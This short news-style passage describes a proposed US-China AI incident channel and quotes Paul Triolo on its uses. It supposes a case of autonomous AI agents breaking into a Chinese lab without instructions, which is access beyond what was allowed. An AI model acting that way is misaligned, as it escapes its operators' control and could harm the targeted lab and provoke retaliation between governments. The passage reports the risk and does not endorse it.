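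The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese lab without instructions to do so, the lab's security team might reasonably take them for American spies. Paul Triolo told VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely reason to use the channel. A quick warning could keep the Chinese government from retaliating with sabotage. But the warning might also reveal what an unreleased model can do, and Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.
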